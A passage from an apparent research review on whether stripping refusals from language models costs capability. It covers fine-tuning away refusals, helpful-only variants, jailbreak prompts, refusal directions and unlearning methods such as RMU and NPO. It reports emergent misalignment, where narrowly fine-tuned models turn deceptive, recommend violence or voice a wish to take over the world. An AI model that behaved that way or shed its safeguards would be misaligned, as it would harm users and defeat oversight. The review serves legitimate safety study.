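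Dombrowski and colleagues first tested knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The smallest model got about 55% right and the largest about 85%, and removing refusals made no significant difference at any size. They counted the letter (A, B, C or D) to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer. A model that would have refused the question still received a score, so its willingness to answer couldn't be mistaken for knowledge. They found similar patterns for chemistry and cybersecurity, and in a second family of models, Qwen2.5.

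When the models had to write their own answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, the quality, as judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku, typically fell by 10 to 30 points after retraining. It hardly changed under the gentler approach. The retrained models knew as much biology as before but wrote worse answers to simple questions, a decline that the multiple-choice scores didn't show.

The copies retrained on harmless material also got worse, within the same range of 10 to 30 points. This suggests that the retraining itself caused much of the decline. These copies aren't quite the control that Halloran's study lacked, because the researchers did not keep the refusals in place. They included the harmless material to test whether ordinary customization removes safeguards by accident. Still, it is hard to conclude from these results that losing refusals made the models worse at trivia.

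Retraining also did less damage to larger models. If that trend holds more widely, Halloran's results for models of 4 to 14 billion weights overstate how much capability a much larger model would lose under the harsher approach. The two studies' findings on knowledge differ. Halloran's retrained models lost about 11% of their MMLU scores on average, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues' models kept their WMDP scores. The studies used different tests and different retraining, which is another reason not to treat either figure as the loss caused by removing refusals.

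### OpenAI's worst-case study

People with enough skill and computing power can retrain a model to stop refusing requests while preserving its capabilities. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models, its researchers tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained the larger model, which has about 120 billion weights, until it refused almost nothing. They found that, with mild adjustments to the training, such a version could keep its capabilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

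That statement comes without before-and-after scores, so we can't tell whether "keep" means no loss or a loss of a point or two. The need for adjustment also suggests that a first attempt might have reduced capability somewhat. But OpenAI had no obvious motive to exaggerate how much capability remained. The study helped the company decide whether to release the model, and the release would have looked safer if removing refusals had badly damaged the model's capabilities.

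The study also shows why tests on dangerous subjects are a bad way to measure how removing refusals affects capability. On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then trained a further version specifically in biology and web search, and its scores on many biology tests rose substantially. They attribute the rise partly to the missing refusals and partly to new skill. GPQA is more informative here because its questions cover ordinary science and give a model little reason to refuse.

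### Helpful-only versions in practice

All these studies altered models that had already learned to refuse. Helpful-only versions don't need this alteration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a helpful-only version among the several that exist during training. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators models with harmlessness training, models without it, or both kinds.

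The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to run influence campaigns in a test, so Anthropic tested the helpful-only version instead. That version still fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign on its own. Removing the refusals revealed the model's ability without adding to it. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored higher, in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the people being influenced were simulated.

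Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI similarly compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, one of the company's closed models. They treated that version as an upper bound on what an attacker could get out of o3.

This practice makes sense only if helpful-only models are at least roughly as capable as the released ones. If refusal training supported a model's abilities, a helpful-only version would be weaker, and safety tests that relied on it would understate the danger. Developers have strong reasons to get this right, so their choice is some evidence, but it reflects what they believe and isn't a measurement. The scores in Anthropic's card come from the final versions unless it specifies otherwise, so the influence-campaign results can't be compared with a helpful-only score for coding or mathematics. The cleanest test would be to run a helpful-only model and its released version on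 the same ordinary benchmarks.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, share one underlying model, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that only their safeguards differ. Comparing them therefore seems at first to be a direct test of whether removing safeguards reduces capability.

Fable and Mythos score almost the same where both scores are available. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well a model carries out scientific research tasks on a computer, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The 0.7-point gap could be due to chance or to Fable's filters, which pass many flagged questions to older models, normally Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than both of those, scored 58.7% on the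 same test. If the older models scored about the same, rerouting roughly 4% of the tasks would produce the gap.

Anthropic lists scores for Mythos but not for Fable on tests that directly cover the restricted subjects, such as protein design, so it provides no comparison where the filters matter most.

However, the pair can't show what happens when refusals are removed, because Mythos still has them. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 pair describes Mythos as having "no safeguards", but it also records that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. The missing safeguards were some of the outer filters. Anthropic reasoned similarly about the first pair in June 2026. It had tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior and expected Fable 5 to behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. The comparison therefore bears only on removing filters,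 and it fits the expectation that removing them does not make a model worse.

Users can also try to get past safeguards without removing them, using specially written prompts that leave the model's weights and trained refusals unchanged. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that these prompts reduced benchmark performance by an average of 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, and 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest.

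## Whether refusal and ability are separate inside the model

Halloran's gentler approach showed that a model can lose many of its refusals and still score nearly as well on tests, but the scores don't show why. Most models should behave the same way if refusing a request and solving an equation depend on different parts of the model. If both depend on the same parts, the good results may be partly due to the choice of models and tests. Researchers who have examined the inner workings of models have found evidence for both views.

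### Concepts as directions

A language model calculates in successive stages called layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, which is the model's internal state at that point. This list is a vector, or an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Many researchers assume that a concept, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the further the state extends in that direction, the more strongly it expresses the concept. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis.

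The side effects of changing one concept depend on the angles between its direction and those of other concepts. Suppose the state is two numbers, (2, 5), French is the direction (1, 0) and politeness is the direction (0, 1). We measure a concept by multiplying the matching numbers in the state and the direction and adding the results, which gives 2 for French and 5 for politeness. Shifting the state by 3 in the French direction raises French to 5 and leaves politeness at 5, because the two directions are perpendicular. If politeness were the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead, the same shift would raise it from 5.2 to 7.

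Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, has linked much refusal behavior to compact internal features. Researchers don't yet know how much these features overlap with the ones that support the model's abilities.

### A geometric theory of the alignment tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, uses this geometry to give the tax a mathematical definition. Safety is an arrow $v$ of length 1. Each ability has an arrow $c_i$, which points in the direction in which a small shift of the state would raise that ability's score fastest. The capability subspace $C$ contains every direction that combines these ability arrows. The tax rate is

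$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v \rVert^2$$

where $P_C\,v$ is the projection of the safety arrow onto the subspace, much like the shadow a stick casts on the ground. With a single ability at an angle $\alpha$ to safety, the rate is $\cos^2\alpha$. At 80 degrees the shadow is 0.17 long and the rate is about 0.03. At 45 degrees the shadow is 0.71 long and the rate is 0.5. At a right angle both are zero.

At 80 degrees, where the rate is 0.03, a shift straight toward safety changes the ability by 17% as much as an equal shift aimed at the ability itself. The rate doesn't mean that test scores drop by 3%. Small rates can also add up. If 20 abilities each lie at 80 degrees to safety and at right angles to one another, their combined rate is about 0.6.

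Training can move the state only so far, partly because developers penalize drift, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Young calls this limit the budget, $B$. For a given change in ability, $\Delta_C$, the largest possible gain in safety is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

This curve is the trade-off frontier. A developer who wants no change in ability sets $\Delta_C$ to zero and can still gain $B \sin\alpha$ in safety, which is 98% of the budget $B$ when $\alpha$ is 80 degrees and 71% when it is 45 degrees.

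Because the tax rate is squared, it doesn't show whether the ability rises or falls. Angles of 80 and 100 degrees both give a rate of 0.03, but if the whole budget goes to safety, the ability rises by $0.17B$ in the first case and falls by $0.17B$ in the second. Young describes a rate of 1 as the case in which any gain in safety reduces capability. But the formula also gives a rate of 1 when the safety and ability arrows coincide, in which case both rise together. The ability falls only when the arrows point in opposite directions.

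In this geometry, removing refusals would reduce an ability only if the directions for refusal and the ability partly aligned, in which case adding refusals should have improved the ability. So if refusal training lowered a model's scores, removing the refusals should raise them, if anything. Real training is less reversible because it can also make a model forget things, which a theory of small shifts doesn't account for.

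Young also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Some overlap is accidental, because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. If 100 unrelated abilities point in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, they add about 100/4,096, or 0.024, to the tax rate, and doubling the dimensions halves that. Other overlap comes from the tasks themselves and won't shrink as models grow. For example, persuasion uses the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry shares knowledge with the synthesis of dangerous compounds, according to Young. But these overlaps are between harmless and harmful abilities, so they matter more for deleting knowledge than for removing refusals.

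The theory makes the strong assumptions that concepts are linear, that shifts are small, and that a single average shift represents what happens across all inputs. The main results also treat safety as one direction, which Young concedes may be too simple for fine distinctions, such as whether a chemistry question is about homework or synthesis.

Young reports no experiments and doesn't count earlier findings that fit the theory as evidence for it. One such finding is the loss of reasoning in *Safety Tax*, which Young attributes to mechanisms that reasoning shares with safety. However, Xie and colleagues avoided most of a similar loss by rewording the training examples. Rewording can't change the angle between safety and reasoning in the model before training, so the angle doesn't explain the part of the loss that rewording avoided.

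To apply the theory to a real model, researchers would have to decide what "safety" means, since refusing a request and recognizing it as harmful may correspond to different directions. They would need to measure the safety direction before safety training, the direction of each ability, the overlaps among the abilities, and how far training moves the state. Because the theory covers one layer at a time, they would have to repeat these measurements for every layer. After safety training, they could test the theory by checking whether the abilities with the highest rates had changed most.

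### The case for separability

Refusal training comes after a model has acquired most of its knowledge, and it can take very few examples. Xie and colleagues needed only ten. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches them which style of answer to give.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to measure this. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. They then let the program use a trained model's weights:

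$$I = C(\text{task}) - C(\text{task} \mid \text{model})$$

Here $C$ is the length of the shortest program, and $I$ is the information about the task that the model already contains. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long. Programs as short as 151 kilobytes performed strongly on some tasks when they could use a pretrained model. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than 90,000 times as much.

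However, the researchers often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to get the best scores out of a pretrained model. Post-training shortened these programs by several orders of magnitude, so it makes existing abilities much easier to reach. The study supports the idea that post-training adds little information, but its tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so it didn't test refusals. Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more post-training data.

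*Represented but misread* (2026) found that in some models, including Gemma 3, less information was available after post-training at the point where the model gives its answer. The paper concludes that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text, but not for the model as a whole. A model can keep knowledge while its use of that knowledge changes, much as in the survey answers that Zahraei and colleagues recovered from models that had refused.

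The more specific shallow alignment hypothesis holds that some post-training changes refusals and other visible behavior more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, finds evidence compatible with this hypothesis in selected models. For instance, safety behavior in some of them depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. But Ulurmak and Kurban caution that locating some refusals does not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter". A finding about one model may not apply to another, and safety also includes behavior other than refusal, such as telling the truth.

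Refusing is also distinct from recognizing harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's gpt-oss, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine of 0.16, an angle of about 81 degrees. The model's states for harmful and harmless requests were very clearly separated, about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. The pattern wasn't the same in all four models tested. Refusals drew specifically on harm in two models and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

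In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced models' ability to give harmful answers instead of removing their refusals. They found that this ability depends on a very small share of the weights. Disabling those weights sharply reduced harmful answers and did limited damage elsewhere, mostly to instruction following. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. The researchers could not isolate factual knowledge with the same method.

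Harmful behavior was much more clearly separated from ordinary ability in aligned models than in pretrained ones. Alignment training therefore seems to change more than a habit of refusing, which supports Ulurmak and Kurban's caution. But it apparently makes harmful behavior more separate from ability, while the argument that removing guardrails reduces capabilities depends on safety and ability becoming more entangled. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that without a controlled experiment it is hard to distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training in general.

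### The case for entanglement

Refusing sensibly requires understanding the text, because killing a computer process is harmless and a polite request can be dangerous. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) reports that early layers build an understanding of harm in context, later layers act on it, and a small group of units near the end works as a gate.

A model thus relies on its general understanding to judge harm and decide whether to refuse, but nothing in this account implies that the understanding depends on refusal. Damage to a model's general abilities would probably make its refusals worse, but losing its refusals wouldn't necessarily damage those abilities.

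Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, offer the main geometric evidence for entanglement. They studied the weights and internal states of five open models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. They identified the directions in which alignment had changed each model's weights most. Then they trained the aligned models further, on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This part improved mathematics more than an equally large part in random directions did, but it also made the models more harmful.

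Ponkshe and colleagues next trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. They concluded that safety is deeply entangled with general learning.

Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that a simple filter on weight changes can't block harmful learning without also blocking useful learning, but they don't show that a model's mathematical ability depends on its refusals. The alignment directions seem to be ones in which the weights are especially sensitive, whatever the model is learning. Alignment also includes helpfulness training, so we should expect some overlap with useful skills. The researchers tried to avoid this overlap by training separate versions only on safe answers, but they started from base models, which probably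 learned to answer questions at the same time.

They also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping internal states, which seems to contradict the clear separation in gpt-oss. Both findings can be true, because two groups of states can overlap in most of several thousand dimensions and still be far apart in one.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones, is evidence that safety isn't a separate part of the model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Unlike a version trained on secure code, the resulting model sometimes recommended violence or expressed a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to programming.

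In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report an earlier finding that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen afterward for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a wider set of tests, on all of which higher scores are better.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
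|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Completing sentences in an aligned way | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Acting ethically when rewards tempt it not to (Machiavelli) | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The model became more deceptive and less ethical but refused harmful requests almost as often as before, so a test of refusals alone would have missed nearly all of the change.

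Insecure code doesn't have this effect on every model. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models on it, and only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. The models usually learned the coding task first, so the researchers could avoid the wider change by stopping early, after an average of 93% of the learning. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models in that test, and stopping early enough to prevent the change always meant giving up more than a tenth of the task.

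In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted the altered model's internal state along the original model's honesty direction. Honesty rose to as much as 79.4%, higher than in the original model, and the share of misaligned answers fell by about half at best. The altered model evidently still had a working direction for honesty, even though it behaved less honestly.

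### Changed conduct or lost capability?

These results don't show whether the models also became less capable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured conduct and capability separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets, for 104 combinations, and tested each for eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Similar training with harmless answers had almost no effect on conduct, so the content of the answers, rather than further training in general, caused the change.

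The researchers express each increase in misconduct as a share of the room left for it to increase. With a rate of misconduct $r$ before training and $r'$ after it,

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

If misconduct rises from 20% to 60% of answers, $\Delta$ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. Its last three columns are in percentage points. Capability is the average change on school science questions, school mathematics and instruction following.

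| Model | Increase in misconduct (Δ) | Capability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
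| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Only two models lost more than 5 points of capability. Llama 3.3 70B behaved much worse but lost only 1.7 points, and three other models behaved worse but scored slightly higher on capability. So a model's behavior can change a lot while its measured abilities stay about the same.

Qwen3-8B gained a point on the capability tests, but the share of its answers that were coherent fell by 26.5 points. The capability tests evidently did not detect a serious decline in the quality of its answers, at least on the kinds of prompts that Domingues and colleagues used to test conduct.

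Hallucination, one of the eight kinds of misconduct, is also hard to classify. It rose in Llama 3.3 70B with a $\Delta$ of 0.41. More false answers make the assistant worse for the user, whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it but answers falsely. Domingues and colleagues think lost capability doesn't account for the changes they saw, but they can't fully rule it out. They also trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

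### Whether the two cases conflict

Arguments that safety is separable from ability mostly concern refusals, while arguments that the two are entangled mostly concern recognizing harm, which needs general understanding, and the values that show in a model's behavior. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly distinguish alignment, which depends on context, from hard limits that should hold in every context.

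Training that corrupted GPT-4o's values hardly reduced its refusals, and in Domingues and colleagues' models it changed refusal rates by at most 6.3 points, sometimes upward. This suggests that refusals and values are not the same thing. If values and abilities were inseparable, the worst-behaved models should also have lost the most ability. Ministral 3 14B fits that pattern, but Llama 3.3 70B doesn't, and Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much capability as Ministral with less than half the increase in misconduct. The two cases are therefore largely compatible, and neither shows that a model needs its refusals to do mathematics or write code.

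The small size of refusal training doesn't by itself prove that removing refusals is harmless, because a small amount of training can have wide effects. In the experiments, a few thousand examples of bad code could change how a large model behaved on almost any subject. Measuring models directly before and after removal gives better evidence.

The emergent misalignment studies show that a model's conduct can get worse while its refusals remain, but they don't establish that its refusals can be removed without changing its conduct. A clean separation would require both. Retraining a model on harmful answers might remove its refusals and also make it deceptive. This possibility partly supports Lee, Loring and Ryan's worry that a model without its safety training would be a different and less predictable system. To check for it, researchers would have to test a model for deception and other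 misconduct after removing its refusals, since the change could easily fail to show up in ordinary capability scores.

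## How unlearning removes a capability, and what else it damages

A developer who uses unlearning tries to remove some of a model's knowledge and leave everything else intact, including its refusals, whereas someone who removes guardrails wants to remove the refusals and keep the knowledge. Unlearning often damages abilities that the developer meant to keep, which is why people cite it in the argument about guardrails. How much damage it does depends on the method, and probably even more on how closely the unwanted knowledge is tied to the rest.

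### What the developer is aiming for

The surest way to make a model forget something is to train it again from scratch without the offending data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat this retrained model as the ideal. After unlearning, a model should behave as if the forget set had never been in its training data. Retraining usually costs too much, so developers alter the finished model instead, by minimizing a sum of two losses:

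$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. In the simplest methods, it is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed, so lowering it raises the prediction loss. The second term rises as the model gets worse at the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. If $\alpha$ is zero, nothing in the loss preserves the model's other capabilities, and if it is very large, the model hardly changes and forgets little.

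The retain set is only a sample of what the model should keep, because nobody can list everything. An ability the sample doesn't exercise has little protection, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that its text becomes less probable. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text in that set, the forget loss is

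$$L_{\text{forget}} = \text{mean}\,\ln p$$

The loss is −0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, −4.6 when $p$ is 0.01 and −9.2 when $p$ is 0.0001. It has no lowest value, so training has no natural stopping point.

The size of the steps makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple classifier in which each example changes the weights in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. In ordinary training, $p$ approaches 1, so the steps shrink as the model learns. In gradient ascent, $p$ approaches 0, so the steps grow to full size and stay there. The weights keep changing even after the model has nothing left to forget, which can damage other abilities that depend on the same weights.

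Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested it on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. A model first learns about all 200 and then has to forget some of them. When they used gradient ascent to remove two authors, the forgetting score peaked after six training steps, then fell sharply along with general usefulness. The forgetting score can fall because researchers compare the model with a retrained one, which doesn't write gibberish. Adding a retain term did not prevent the collapse. Developers can stop training early, but the right moment varies from case to case with no clear pattern.

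### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the push fade. They took the loss from DPO and kept only the worse answer of each pair, which is now the text to forget:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\;\text{mean}\,\ln\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $r$ is how probable the text is now, relative to its probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. This loss can't fall below zero. Its push on the weights equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

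$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta}+1}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. An example that the model has already forgotten therefore has almost no further effect. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that a model's drift under gradient ascent grows in proportion to the number of steps, while its drift under NPO grows only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. NPO therefore delays the damage but does not rule it out.

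On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an unlearned model's answers were statistically distinguishable from those of a retrained one. When the task was to forget 20 of the 200 authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed this test while keeping most of the model's usefulness. Raising the weight on the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and usefulness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain data preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. Raising the weight further to 5 made forgetting worse.

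These good results seem to depend on careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues' versions had passed the statistical test when the model had ten authors to forget. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran NPO on that task with nearly the same model, and NPO failed the same test by a very large margin.

After unlearning with NPO, the model also answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with wrong facts. This counts as success on TOFU, because a model that had never heard of the authors might do the same, but a user would see it as hallucination. Training the model to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors avoids this, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, models trained this way also gave that answer to common-sense questions.

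### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal state instead of its output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer and a random direction $u$, an arrow of length 1. Whenever the model reads text from the forget set, training pushes its state at that layer toward a point far out along $u$. Whenever it reads text from the retain set, training holds the state where it was:

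$$L_{\text{forget}} = \text{mean}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - c\,u \rVert^2 \qquad\quad L_{\text{retain}} = \text{mean}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\text{old}}$ is the original model's state for a token, $h_{\text{new}}$ is the altered model's state for the same token, and $c$ sets how far out the target lies. Only three layers change, but the later layers then receive a state unlike anything they learned to process, so they can't produce a sensible answer. An earlier version steered the state toward that of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the effect came from the size of the state and that a random direction worked just as well. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically that this kind of steering lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it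 writes.

Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a fixed target, so its forget loss has a minimum and training can converge. Its damage is also more local, falling mainly on harmless text that produces activations similar to those from the forget set, which in practice means text on neighboring subjects.

### One removal in numbers

Li and colleagues published RMU together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to dangerous knowledge or closely related to it, so that the test doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses should get 25% right.

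They used RMU on biology and cybersecurity knowledge in three open models, with Wikipedia articles as the retain set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU, with harmless subjects from MMLU in the lower rows.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
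| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

A single removal can be quite selective. Scores on the targeted hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to chance, while scores on broad knowledge dropped by only 1 or 2 points. Zephyr's score on hazardous chemistry, which the researchers had not targeted, stayed at 45.8%. Conversational ability also declined only slightly.

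But the models also lost ordinary knowledge of virology. Zephyr and Yi did about as well as guessing on virology questions that a student might meet in an introductory course, and all three models lost at least 20 points in computer security. These losses barely show in the overall MMLU score because it covers 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, Zephyr's losses in virology and computer security would lower the average by 0.8 points.

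Older methods did much worse on Zephyr. LLMU, which includes gradient ascent, lowered the hazardous biology score by only 4 points but MMLU by 13, and the model's conversation rating fell from 7.3 to 1.0 on a ten-point scale. With another method, SCRUB, the model still scored 51.2% on MMLU, but its conversation rating fell to 1.4. A model can evidently still answer many multiple-choice questions correctly when it can no longer hold a conversation, so multiple-choice scores alone can make unlearning look much less damaging than it is.

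### Newer results

Wang and colleagues compared several methods on Zephyr-7B in November 2026. They averaged the scores for the two hazardous subjects and focused the MMLU test on closely related subjects, where the damage should be greatest. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows the points lost on MMLU for each point removed from WMDP.

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU points lost per WMDP point removed |
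|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 60.8% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 24.5% | 24.3% | 1.2 |
| NPO | 41.2% | 44.0% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 35.6% | 42.4% | 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues' method (low-rank version) | 34.5% | 49.3% | 0.6 |

Gradient ascent reduced the model to chance on the hazardous questions, but also on everything else. With NPO, the model lost fewer points in total, but NPO also removed much less of the hazardous capability, so it was no more selective. Even the best method lowered the model's score on the harmless questions by about 11 points.

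Wang and colleagues' method works much like the one that Sun and colleagues used to protect general abilities during safety training. It finds the directions that the model's internal state hardly uses when the model reads the retain set, and adds an edit that responds only to the part of a state lying along those directions. Suppose the state has two dimensions, ordinary biology lies along (1, 0), and some hazardous knowledge lies along (0.8, 0.6). The edit responds only to the second number, so it changes the hazardous knowledge, where that number is 0.6, and leaves ordinary biology alone, where it is zero. If the hazardous knowledge also lay along (1, 0), the edit could not affect it, and a developer would have to either leave it in or damage ordinary biology.

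The method's advantage over RMU is less certain on a larger model. Wang and colleagues report that Yi-34B scored 51.2% on hazardous biology after RMU and 45.2% after their own method. Li and colleagues had reported 30.7% after RMU on the same test, and the RMU scores for cybersecurity and MMLU are identical in the two studies. If the older biology figure is right, RMU removed considerably more hazardous biology knowledge than the new method, and its MMLU score was only 0.4 points lower.

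One of the best reported results of 2026 comes from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which redirects the model's internal state while it is running and leaves the weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. That is only slightly better than what RMU achieved in 2024. Because the method doesn't change the weights, the knowledge must still be in them.

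A score close to 25% isn't necessarily the right goal, either. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 of the cybersecurity questions, in which the researchers judged 20 to be harmless. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file. A perfectly selective method would leave those 20 alone and reduce the other 108 to guessing. For Zephyr, which started at 44%, this gives a target of

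$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.44 \times 20}{128} \approx 28\%$$

if the model did as well on the harmless questions as on the rest. They look easier than the rest, and if it originally got all 20 right, the target rises to about 37%. A model that scores 26% or 28% has therefore probably forgotten some things that every system administrator needs to know.

### Why nearby subjects suffer

Part of the damage to virology came from the retain set, which consisted of Wikipedia articles on general topics and so contained little to show which parts of biology the model should keep. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but they found that RMU worked better with a retain set unlike the forget set, because otherwise the model relearned what it was supposed to forget. This suggests that the harmless texts have much in common with the forget set.

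*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* argues that this overlap limits unlearning more seriously than any flaw in the methods. Much of the relevant knowledge in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity is dual-use. Understanding how a virus spreads, for example, helps someone design a vaccine or a weapon, so deleting that knowledge to stop the weapon maker also hinders the vaccine researcher. Even after a narrow deletion, a model that has lost one route to a harmful substance might propose another that uses different materials. Barez and colleagues think such side effects are hard to predict because a model's knowledge is entangled.

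They see privacy as the most promising use of unlearning because the developer wants to remove specific, identifiable data. TOFU is close to that case. Hardly anything else in the model depends on the life of an invented author, which may be why Zhang and colleagues could eventually remove 90% of the invented authors and keep the model useful. Expert virology is harder to remove because it shares facts, vocabulary and methods with medicine.

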